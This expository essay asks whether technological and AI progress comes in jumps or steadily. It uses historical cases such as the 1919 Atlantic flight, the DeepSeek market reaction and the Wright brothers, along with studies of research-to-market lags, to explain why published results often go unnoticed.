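The 1919 transatlantic flight is a clear example of steady progress producing a sudden record. For about eighty years, passenger liners had been the fastest way to cross the Atlantic, and they had gradually become faster. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, about four times as fast as the record liner.

The speed of planes had not jumped. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner of 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the shortest crossing was about 1,600 miles. For sixteen years planes gained speed and range without affecting the transatlantic record, because none could complete the trip. When one finally did, the record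 reflected all those gains in speed at once. Aircraft speed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years' progress, in 1956.

In 1918, someone who looked only at transatlantic records would have had no warning of the crossing, but the increasing range of planes could have shown them it was coming. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize for it before the war. Grace makes a similar point about the intercontinental missile. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel extremely fast to reach another continent. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted that the first rocket to cross an ocean would break the speed record by a wide margin.

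Steady gains in reliability can make AI suddenly useful. Suppose a business will hand over a 100-step task only if the AI succeeds at least 90% of the time. The AI then needs an accuracy of about 99.9% per step, so an improvement from 90% to 99% per step isn't enough for the business to start using it. Once the AI is accurate enough, the business also benefits from other improvements made in the meantime, such as higher speed and lower prices.

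### Christiano's case and Yudkowsky's

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, argued in a 2018 essay that AI would probably transform the world through continuous progress. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, and a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build. So before anyone has an AI that changes everything, somebody should have one that changes nearly as much. Continuous progress can still be very fast. Christiano expected world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, and even the four-year doubling would be far faster than any growth on record.

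Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, expects more sudden jumps in ability. One of his arguments is that a modest change in the brain gave humans far greater abilities than chimpanzees have. Human brains are only about three times as large and built on much the same plan, yet only humans have built cities and rockets. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so it left easy improvements unused. He expects AI companies to find the intermediate abilities first because they are looking for useful abilities on purpose.

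Yudkowsky also argues that AI could improve AI, and compares this with a nuclear reactor. If each fission triggers k others on average, and k is less than 1, a single fission leads to a total of

1 / (1 − k)

If each fission in a nuclear chain reaction causes k more on average, a single fission leads to a total of 10, counting itself, when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k exceeds 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. If k stands for the further improvement that each improvement in AI makes possible, a smooth rise in k could end in an explosion. Christiano can accept much of this, because AI that speeds up research a little should arrive before AI that speeds it up a lot. The remaining disagreement is over how much the world will have changed, and how much warning people will have had, before k reaches 1.

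Google DeepMind largely sided with Christiano in 2025. Its safety plans assume that general ability will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps. DeepMind cited the AI Impacts study as evidence that jumps are rare where many people are working hard on the same goal. It also cited research that had predicted average scores on broad benchmarks to within about 20 percentage points for models trained with ten times as much computation. Single tasks were less predictable, but DeepMind's researchers found only a few on which a new model had gone straight from guessing to above 90%.

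DeepMind assumes that ability grows smoothly with research effort, which doesn't have to mean smoothly over time. If AI takes over much of the research, effort and ability could both multiply within months, and DeepMind would still count that as smooth. A government with a fixed timetable for writing laws would experience it as a jump. DeepMind also allowed that a new paradigm could follow a different trend, and that outsiders could find a better way to use a model already on sale.

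A commenter on the LessWrong post *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which discusses Schaeffer's paper of the same name, objected to explaining breakthroughs by trendlines. The commenter argued that Go programs had stalled before AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, and that progress would have stopped without a new method, even though people can describe AlphaGo as continuing the earlier trend. In this account, a long smooth trend consists of many S-shaped curves, each from a different idea, and nothing guarantees that the next idea will come. This is a good argument against assuming that trends must continue, but it doesn't show that jumps are common, because new ideas that arrive often enough still add up to a fairly smooth line.

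### What evidence could decide between them

Surprise can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect a lot of it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a jump after a surprise are

odds after = odds before × P(surprise if there was a jump) / P(surprise if progress was steady)

Public surprise is weak evidence that progress jumped. Suppose a jump would surprise the public 95% of the time, and steady progress that crosses a threshold would do so 80% of the time. Someone who thought a jump was 50% likely should raise that to only 54% after seeing the public surprised. These numbers are invented, but the two rates can't be far apart when most people follow neither the papers nor the benchmarks. Jumps can also happen without surprising the people closest to them. Nuclear weapons were a jump equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress, but the scientists at the first test had spent years trying to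 produce that explosion.

Accuracy on single steps is better evidence of why a model's success on whole tasks has leapt. If accuracy per step has climbed as before, a threshold explains the leap, but if it has leapt too, something more unusual has happened. Zhao recommends recording whether a run is still correct at fixed points, and giving models the same opening steps in tasks of different lengths. Repeated runs of the same task would help distinguish a model that is unreliable at everything from one that always solves some tasks and never solves others.

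Researchers also need results from many models of closely spaced sizes and dates. With one model a year, even smooth progress can look like a series of jumps, which may explain some of the unevenness in MATH scores. Testers should keep the prompts, tools and computation per answer the same, or an improvement in elicitation will look like a better model. Someone also has to choose the measure and draw the expected trendline before the new model comes out, which would answer the complaint about trendlines drawn afterwards.

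DeepMind's version of continuity compares progress with the computation and research effort behind each model. A score that doubles in a month is ordinary progress if those inputs grew tenfold, but a discontinuity if they barely changed. Outsiders can measure accuracy per step on any open-weight model, but they can't plot it against research effort that companies don't disclose.

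## Why public results go unnoticed

People are also surprised by results that companies have disclosed, because few people read the disclosures. One of the clearest examples comes from outside AI. On Sunday 3 May 1998, *The New York Times* ran a front-page story about possible new cancer drugs connected with EntreMed, a biotechnology company. EntreMed's shares had closed at about $12 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52. They closed above $30 for the next three weeks, and shares in other biotechnology companies also rose.

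The *Times* story on EntreMed in May 1998 contained no new result. *Nature* and several newspapers, including the *Times* itself, had reported the research more than five months earlier. The economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev concluded that enthusiastic public attention had raised the share price permanently, even though no one had presented new information. If share prices reflected all published information, EntreMed's would have jumped in 1997 and not in May 1998.

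We can't tell from the size of the rise how many investors had missed the research. Readers can see from a front page that editors think a story matters, and investors also know that millions of other people are reading it. Someone who had known about the drugs since 1997 could sensibly buy on Monday morning just because they expected others to. But that reasoning only works if many buyers are hearing the news for the first time.

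### DeepSeek, day by day

Similarly, AI specialists had followed DeepSeek for more than a year before most people heard of it. Understanding AI named it in May 2024 as one of three Chinese AI companies to watch, according to its later article *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock*.

On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose open-weight model, with a paper that gave its training cost. Training had taken 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

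2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

Specialists noticed this figure immediately. The same day, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in a post reproduced by Maginative that DeepSeek had trained a frontier-grade model on "a joke of a budget". Willison called the cost by far the most interesting detail and noted that Meta had used 11 times as many chip hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, a newsletter article published before R1's release, suggested that V3 might "change the equation for training costs".

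DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model it had built from V3, on Monday 20 January 2025. It was Donald Trump's inauguration day and a public holiday, so American stock exchanges were closed. Eight days later, Ball (2025) wrote in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that the AI community, at least on X, had talked about little else since the release.

Investors took longer to react. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, dates the main price movements to between Friday 24 and Monday 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated. According to Sherwood News' *A quick and dirty timeline of the market's DeepSeekFreak* (2025), American technology insiders became convinced over that weekend that R1 threatened the big US companies' strategy. That Sunday, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free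 app in Apple's US store, according to CDO Magazine. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's shares were down 13% before trading opened on Monday. They closed down 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion and the largest one-day loss in value for any US company until then, according to NBC DFW.

DeepSeek's training cost had been public for 32 days when it alarmed investors. DW reported that DeepSeek had explained its small budget in a paper of 20 January, but the figure came from the V3 paper in December.

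Until DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, OpenAI had the only reasoning model of that quality on the market. R1 was also much cheaper for developers, at $2.19 per million output tokens compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. An investor who had read the V3 paper in December would still have learned something from the release, but very little more about the model in the following week.

DeepSeek may not have caused the crash. Understanding AI suspects that traders were anticipating an announcement by President Trump, and notes that Nvidia's shares did not fall again once he had made it. The article admits that it can't prove this. Shares in power companies that had risen on expected demand from AI also fell sharply, which gives some support to the usual explanation that DeepSeek was the cause. Whatever started the fall, journalists blamed DeepSeek, and their stories led many more people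 to look up the company.

Even after investors noticed DeepSeek, they may have misread it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling". The Nasdaq 100, an index that includes many technology companies, regained its losses within days. A year later, Sherwood News reported that Nvidia's shares had risen 60% since the crash. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

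### Why people noticed R1 and not V3

Two days after the crash, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that people had reacted to the wrong model. He called V3 "the real innovation" and said it should have caught their attention a month earlier, as it had caught Anthropic's. DeepSeek had found impressive ways to make training more efficient. R1 added a second stage of training that essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1, and he thought this stage had probably been very cheap.

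He also argued that V3's cost was no great surprise. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models of a year earlier, by an amount that would itself halve the cost. So the ordinary trend predicted a model that was cheaper by a factor of

4 × 2 = 8

Amodei disclosed only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of those American models, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much, a smaller drop than the trend predicted, so anyone who had been following costs should have been only mildly surprised in December. Amodei had reason to be biased, though. He ran a competitor, and his essay argued for stricter American controls on chip exports to China, a case that DeepSeek's success seemed to undermine.

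In a footnote, Amodei suggested that R1 attracted so much attention because it was the first model to show users its reasoning. OpenAI's o1 showed only the final answer. Showing the reasoning was an interface choice unrelated to how good the model was, like ChatGPT's chat window, which had made existing abilities easier to see. This plausibly explains why people liked the app. It explains the timing less well, because anyone could have read R1's reasoning from 20 January, a week before the crash.

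Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had covered R1 on 21 January and mentioned its low cost and what it meant for American chip controls. He still "totally failed to anticipate" the wider reaction. Looking back on the day of the crash, he thought the biggest shock was that a Chinese company had caught up with the leading American ones. People also reacted to the low costs and to DeepSeek having caught up despite the controls.

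Thompson had seen this happen before. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei announced a phone with an advanced chip made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer. SMIC had produced a chip of that generation a year earlier, and Thompson had written about it at the time. Officials in Washington had missed that result, and the phone surprised them because it contradicted what they believed about China. Thompson blames their reaction for a dramatic expansion of the chip controls.

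Thompson himself made a different mistake. He understood R1 within a day of its release but misjudged what everyone else already knew, as OpenAI's staff perhaps had before ChatGPT.

### A faster reaction to Kimi K3

Eighteen months later, investors seem to have reacted at once when Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. K3 came third on an index of model quality compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compared how share prices moved around the two releases.

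| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI company) | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI company) | No data | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from the two releases. R1 suggested that good AI might need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed, which was bad news for Nvidia. K3 cost only 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to run through Artificial Analysis's whole set of tests ($2,437 against $3,443). Its release was mainly bad news for companies that sold similar models and had little else to sell. Before K3,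 Zhipu had offered the best open-weight model on the index.

Taboga warns against reading the table as a measure of the models' effect on share prices. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies in general, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Such news could have made the falls larger or smaller, so the figures are not even an upper limit on the effect of each release. The dates are also partly arbitrary, because Taboga took them from market commentary, and commentators tend to connect a fall with whatever was in the news that day.

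The fall in the S&P 500 could therefore have had little to do with K3. The losses at Zhipu and MiniMax are harder to explain without K3, since Alibaba, a large Chinese company that also develops AI models, lost only 0.7% and Xiaomi gained 3.9%.

Investors may have learned from January 2025 to watch Chinese releases. They also had less to work out in July 2026, because they could see K3's price and rank immediately. Two episodes are too few to tell which of these mattered, or whether investors will react as quickly next time.

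### Who talked about DeepSeek, and when

Share prices record only what investors did. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) studied how 17 groups of users on Bluesky, a social network, discussed the same news in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*. Six groups were connected with AI, such as AI researchers and artists opposed to AI, and the other eleven were academic disciplines. Huynh and colleagues found the members through "starter packs", lists of recommended accounts on a subject, and collected every post from January and February 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek by name.

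After R1's release on 20 January, posts rose slightly in the groups closest to the technology: AI research, general AI topics, computer science and engineering. Groups further from the technology hardly reacted until 27 January, the day of the crash, when nearly all of them reacted together. In ten of the eleven groups with enough data for a reliable estimate, activity peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after the start of that day.

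Interest peaked among sociologists and computer scientists at the same time, which suggests that most people heard the news from a common source outside their own circle, such as the press. If it had passed gradually from experts to their followers and then to others, sociologists' interest should have peaked well after computer scientists'.

Huynh and colleagues tried to separate these two routes with a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. In the model, a user who has not yet posted about DeepSeek starts to do so at the rate

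β × (number of followed accounts now posting about it) + μ

Here β measures how strongly people respond to the accounts they follow, and μ measures the pull of everything else, including news coverage. To estimate μ for 27 January, the researchers looked only at users who followed nobody posting about DeepSeek at the time. They also calculated a spreading number, R₀, for each group. If R₀ is above 1, talk about the subject can grow within the group by itself, but if it is below 1, the talk dies out unless outside news keeps it going.

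| Group | Share who posted about DeepSeek | Outside pull on 27 January, compared with normal | R₀ at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 10.7% | 19 times | 1.37 |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78 times | 1.46 |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342 times | 1.03 |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505 times | 1.40 |
| Genetics and biotechnology | 2.0% | 76 times | 0.74 |

AI researchers had probably been posting about DeepSeek before the crash, which made their normal level higher, so their low multiple doesn't mean they ignored the crash. Economists had posted much less about DeepSeek before 27 January, so their jump was large. Geneticists would soon have stopped discussing it if the news hadn't covered it.

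The R₀ figures are less certain than the dates. The model allows for unusual outside news only on 27 January, so it counts the small reaction to R1's release a week earlier as spread between users. It also doesn't account for posts that Bluesky's own feeds recommended. Starter packs favour prominent accounts, and posting is a poor measure of noticing. Almost nine in ten members of the AI research group never posted about DeepSeek in those two months, though most of them had probably heard of it.

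### Papers about yesterday's models

Academic papers often describe models that better ones have already overtaken, so someone who turns to research because they distrust newspapers and social media might still get an outdated picture. To measure this lag, Gringras and Salahshoor screened 112,303 candidate papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and identified 18,574 that tested language models on practical work in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming.

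To compare models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The scale gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a score of 150. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and listed the models the paper had tested. For every paper whose models had scores, Gringras and Salahshoor then calculated

gap = score of the best public model on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

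The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The best public models were improving by about 12.5 points a year, so the median gap is roughly ten months of progress. About one paper in six had tested the best model available.

The gap was also growing by about 4 points a year, because researchers were moving to better models only about two-thirds as fast as companies were releasing them. In the first quarter of 2026, the best model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024.

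The size of the gap depends heavily on guessed test dates. Only 18% of the papers with readable full text stated when the researchers ran their tests. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. The 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model had a median gap of only 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress.

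Researchers who record their test dates may be more careful and also choose newer models, or the assumed delay may be too short. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a full year between test and publication, the median for the whole collection fell to 3.83 points, close to the figure for papers with stated dates. When they assumed no delay, it rose to 14.84. The gap remained positive and kept growing under every assumption they tried, so the direction of the result is much more certain than the 10.45 figure.

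A long delay before publication would reflect better on the researchers than a delay before testing, but it would be no better for their readers. A doctor who opens a new journal cares how out of date the results are that day, regardless of when the delay occurred.

Readers can also miss which model a paper tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, and such claims became more common over time. In their invented example, a study tests GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, without reasoning or tools, and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI fails at clinical diagnosis, and its readers can't tell that much better models were already on sale. Many papers said only that they had tested "ChatGPT", without giving a precise version.

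As Gringras and Salahshoor point out, none of this shows that the papers' findings are wrong. A result about GPT-4o remains true of GPT-4o, and a newer model might fail the same test. The two did not repeat any of the experiments with better models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. They compared papers with negative and positive conclusions and found no clear difference in how outdated the models were.

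The audit doesn't explain why researchers use older models either. A hospital team may know that a better model exists but lack the money to test it on thousands of cases, or may have finished the work before the model came out. But someone who relies on the team's paper is still as badly informed as someone who wasn't paying attention. Some AI experts have fallen behind too, predicting future dates for things AI had already done.

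### Inattention or reasonable doubt?

Some people who seem to have missed a result saw it and didn't believe it. They often have good reason, since companies exaggerate and many promising papers lead nowhere. They need better evidence before they change their minds, whereas hearing about the result would be enough for someone who had missed it.

By that test, EntreMed is a case of inattention. The front-page story of May 1998 offered no further proof that the cancer drugs worked. An investor who had read about them in 1997 and dismissed them, reasonably thinking that most such discoveries come to nothing, would have had no scientific reason to reconsider.

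DeepSeek is more complicated, because people could doubt two separate claims. One was that training V3 had cost under $6 million. DeepSeek's paper stated that this figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments, but Bank of America still called the claim "misleading" for leaving those out, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei cited reports, which he couldn't confirm, that DeepSeek owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth around $1 billion. A company with that much hardware would have spent far more than $6 million to reach V3.

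Even the cost of the final run came from DeepSeek alone. Amodei took the figure at face value but noted that outsiders could check the size of the model and not the amount of text in its training. Thompson checked whether the numbers were at least consistent. By his estimate, V3 needed about 333 billion calculations for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its 2,048 chips could together perform at most 3.97 billion billion calculations a second. At full speed, the training would have taken

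(333 billion × 14.8 trillion) / 3.97 billion billion ≈ 1.24 million seconds

or about 14 days. The reported chip hours amount to 57 days, so the chips needed to run at only about a quarter of their maximum speed. DeepSeek's figure was therefore plausible, although the calculation takes its word for the number of tokens.

The other claim was that V3 and R1 were nearly as good as the best American models. Doubting this was harder to justify, because anyone with the right hardware could download the models and test them. It was sensible for investors to wait a few days for outside analyses of R1, but V3 had been out for a month, which was long enough to find out how good it was.

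Doubt about the cost can't explain why investors sold in late January. Two days after the crash, Amodei still had no way to confirm the figure, so sceptics had as much reason to distrust it on 27 January as on 26 December. Between those dates, R1 had come out, its app had reached the top of a chart where millions of people could see it, and many people had started talking about it.

It can be perfectly reasonable not to look. Checking a claim is worthwhile if

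p × B > c

where p is the chance that the claim is true and important, B is the benefit of finding out early, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose one AI announcement in a hundred matters to a particular investor, and checking each one takes a day. Finding the one that matters takes a hundred days of work on average, and most investors have better uses for their time. They wait until an editor, an app chart or a falling share price picks out the important result for them. Millions of other people rely on the same few signals, so a result that has been public for weeks can seem to everyone to have arrived on the same morning.

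## How long earlier inventions took to reach the market

ChatGPT came out ten months after InstructGPT and five and a half years after the transformer. Whether those lags are short depends on the comparison. Published average lags for earlier inventions range from about seven to forty-five years, largely because researchers chose different start and end points.

### Where the clock starts and stops

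The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 76 large American manufacturers which of their new products they could not have developed without recent academic research, or could have developed only after a delay of a year or more. Mansfield reported in *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991) that about 11% of the products introduced between 1975 and 1985 met this test, and that they went on sale an average of about seven years after the research. Mansfield counted from the last finding each product depended on and left out research more than 15 years old, so no lag in the study could be longer than that. The average lag was 7.2 years in an earlier survey with no such limit, which suggests that the limit had little effect on the average, though the two samples differed in other ways.

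*The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) used citations to link 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research papers. When a patent cited a paper directly, the gap between them averaged about seven years, and it was longer when the link ran through a chain of other papers and patents. These gaps run only to the patent. A product may come much later, and many patented inventions never go on sale.

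Adams (1990), in *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth*, studied a later effect, that of science on an industry's productivity. Adams counted scientific papers by field, weighted them by how many scientists of each kind the industry employed, and found that this stock of knowledge best explained productivity after a delay of roughly 20 years, or 30 for science that reached the industry through other industries. Adams and Sveikauskas (1993), in *Academic Science, Industrial R&D, and the Growth of Inputs*, describe how such delays arise. New science makes it more worthwhile for companies to do their own research, and output grows only after that research succeeds.

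In medicine, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008) traced the origins of treatments that at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had claimed to be effective. For each, they found the earliest paper or patent describing how to prepare, isolate or synthesise the substance. The median time from that description to the first such highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*.

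In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied how 15 technologies spread to 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Later estimates with more technologies are similar. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper, gives 41 years for 31.

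| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Last academic finding the product needed | First commercial introduction | 7 years |
| Ahmadpoor and Jones | Publication of a paper | Patent that cites it | About 7 years if the link is direct |
| Adams | Publication of academic research | Growth in an industry's productivity | About 20 years |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | First paper or patent on a substance | First very highly cited study claiming that it works | 24 years |
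| Comin and Hobijn | Invention of a technology | Adoption by a country, averaged over all countries | 45 years |

Mansfield's measure ends at about the point where Comin and Hobijn's begins. Comin and Hobijn's average also includes countries that got a technology generations after the first users did. Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018) gives the example of the spinning machinery of 1779, which took 130 years to reach the average country, long after British mill owners had grown rich from it.

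The kind of company matters as well. Mansfield fitted a line to the lags that firms reported:

lag in years = 5.72 + 0.38 × annual sales in billions of dollars

Mansfield's regression predicts that a firm with sales of $1 billion would take about six years to bring academic research to market, and one with sales of $10 billion about nine and a half. A metals company would take 5.68 years longer than these estimates. Mansfield thought that development often takes longer in large firms, and noted that some small firms exist only to sell one piece of academic research. The regression explained only 30% of the variation.

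Adding such lags together to estimate the whole journey from laboratory to everyday use can be misleading. In *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) reviewed 23 studies of delays in health research and found that hardly any two measured the same thing. People often say that evidence takes 17 years to reach medical practice. Three publications give that figure, but each measured different points in the process. One of them had added up averages from several studies and used a single figure for a stage that could take from 6 to 13 years. Allowing for that range changed its estimate from 17 years to between 17 and 23.

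### One vaccine with four different lags

The COVID-19 vaccines made from messenger RNA (mRNA) show how much the measured time to market depends on the starting point. Cells use mRNA as temporary instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for one protein of a virus, so that the patient's cells make the protein and the immune system learns to recognise it.

In 1990 researchers injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the protein it coded for. But mRNA breaks down easily, does not enter cells easily, and causes inflammation because the immune system responds as if to an infection. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically altering some of its building blocks largely prevented the inflammation. Other groups worked on tiny fat droplets that protect RNA and carry it into cells, and in 2018 American regulators approved the first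 drug that used them. In 2017 researchers studying an earlier coronavirus described how to hold its spike protein, the part that attaches to human cells, in the shape that antibodies need to recognize.

By January 2020 the only thing missing for a vaccine was the new virus's genetic sequence, which Chinese scientists published that month. The American company Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March, and Britain authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December.

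The lag was therefore 30 years if counted from the mouse experiment, 15 from the altered building blocks, three from the stabilised spike protein, or less than eleven months from the sequence. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues' method would give roughly the longest of these. Mansfield's method, which counts from the last finding needed, would give one of the two shortest.

Money and urgency shortened the last stage too. Governments ordered doses of Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, companies overlapped stages of testing they would normally run one after another, and the virus was so common that trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years. A forecast for 2020 based on that record would have been badly wrong, because the slow parts of the work were already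 done.

### The Wright brothers, 1903 to 1908

Orville and Wilbur Wright had a working aeroplane for years before most people believed they did. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights on a beach in North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds. They spent the next two seasons improving the machine over a cow pasture near Dayton, Ohio. On 5 October 1905 Wilbur circled the pasture for 39 minutes, covering about 24 miles.

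The Wright brothers' flights were not exactly secret. A trolley line ran past their field, and a beekeeper named Amos Root, who had watched a flight in 1904, published an account in his magazine, *Gleanings in Bee Culture*. In May 1906 the US Patent Office granted the brothers a patent that included drawings of the plane's control system. But they had stopped flying after October 1905 and refused to show anyone the aeroplane until they had a buyer, since a competent engineer who saw it might copy it. The War Department, which had already wasted money on another inventor's flying machine, turned them away. In January 1906 *Scientific American* doubted the reports from Ohio, partly because it reasonably assumed that American reporters would have found out about something so sensational.

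On 8 August 1908 Wilbur Wright astonished spectators at a racecourse near Le Mans, France, by banking and turning at will. "We are beaten," said Léon Delagrange, a leading French pilot. The flight lasted less than two minutes, and French pilots had already stayed up longer, but their planes mostly skidded around turns. The Wrights steered by twisting the wings so that one side lifted more than the other. French builders had heard a lecture about the brothers' gliders in 1903 and copied their general shape without understanding the controls.

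The Wright brothers' 1908 aeroplane was much the same design as their 1905 one, though it had a stronger engine and could carry a passenger. Most of the improvement that shocked France had happened three years earlier in Ohio. In the terms used for AI research, descriptions of the aeroplane existed, but few people had noticed, and outsiders could neither use it nor easily reproduce it. The public therefore saw about five years of progress all at once, in a two-minute flight. The time to market would not look unusual in a study like Mansfield's, because the US Army bought its first plane in 1909, less than six years after the first flight.

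### Electric motors and the factories built for steam

An invention can also be on sale for decades before it does much for the economy. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (Paul David, 1990) describes how this happened with electric power in American factories. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share didn't pass half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s than in the decade before, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

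Factory buildings caused most of the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, arranged to suit the belts rather than the work. Factories had several floors to keep the shafts short, and heavy frames to support the shafts. The whole system turned even if only one machine was in use.

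Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel but little more. The larger gain came from giving every machine its own small motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor in a lighter building with room for cranes and daylight. They could also stop one section for repairs without stopping the rest. But this required a new factory, and an owner whose old one still made money had good reason to wait until it wore out. Cheap power from the public supply also came late, and few people yet knew how to design the new plants.

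Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use and that keeps improving. *The idea of productivity* (2021) says that such technologies can have long lags while standards develop and costs fall, and that they need complementary inventions and investment. The resulting pattern is called a productivity J-curve. At first companies spend time and money reorganising and get little measurable output from it, so their productivity seems to stall or fall. It rises later, once the reorganisation starts to increase output.

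Economy-wide effects don't always take decades. *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, by Fieldhouse and Mertens, estimates that if the US government fully funded the research authorised by a recent law, productivity would start to rise within a few years and be 0.2–0.4% higher after seven years or more. That is much quicker than the 20 years Adams found, but Fieldhouse and Mertens count from government funding for both basic and applied research, while Adams counts from academic papers.

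Comin and Hobijn's figures also leave out much of what mattered in David's factories, because they measure only the time until a country adopts a technology, however little the country uses it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* therefore estimates both when each country adopted each technology and how intensively the country used it. If two countries' adoption curves have the same shape, a later start moves a curve to the right, and less use moves it down. Marginal Revolution reports that poor countries have been narrowing the gap in when they adopt technologies but falling further behind in how much they use them. *How do new technologies diffuse* estimates that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

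### Looking back from the winners

All these histories begin with something that succeeded, and so do most of the measured lags. Such lags can't tell a reader of a new paper what to expect. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 promising papers eventually lead to major products, and that the median product arrives after seven years. Someone who interviews the ten successful teams will conclude that the research gave about seven years' warning. Someone who had read one of the thousand papers when it came out should have given it a 1% chance of leading to a major product at all. The chance of a product within t years is

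P(product within t years) = q × F(t)

where q is the share of papers that ever succeed and F(t) is the share of those successes that arrive within t years. Here q is 0.01 and F(7) is 0.5, so the chance of a product within seven years is 0.5%. Studies of lags estimate F and are usually silent about q.

To estimate q, researchers have to follow papers for years after publication. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes a study that followed 101 articles published in leading science journals between 1979 and 1983, all of which clearly promised a major medical application. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of the proposed treatments or preventive measures in a randomised trial, and 19 of those had at least one positive result. Five were in licensed use and one was in wide use.

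These rates may be a little too low, because the study stopped counting after 20 to 24 years. If half of all successful treatments take longer than 24 years, as Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues' median implies, the study could have missed about as many successes as it counted. This correction is rough because the two studies define success differently, and it would still leave about nine in ten of the promises unfulfilled.

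*Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger count, of medical papers cited in UpToDate, an online reference that doctors consult while treating patients. Between 2011 and 2020, about 37,000 papers were cited there and 2.4 million others were not, so around 1.5% succeeded. Half of the cited papers appeared there within a year of publication. Medical research seems to reach doctors almost at once if we count only those papers, but a typical paper never reaches them. Being cited in a reference work is also much easier than becoming a product.

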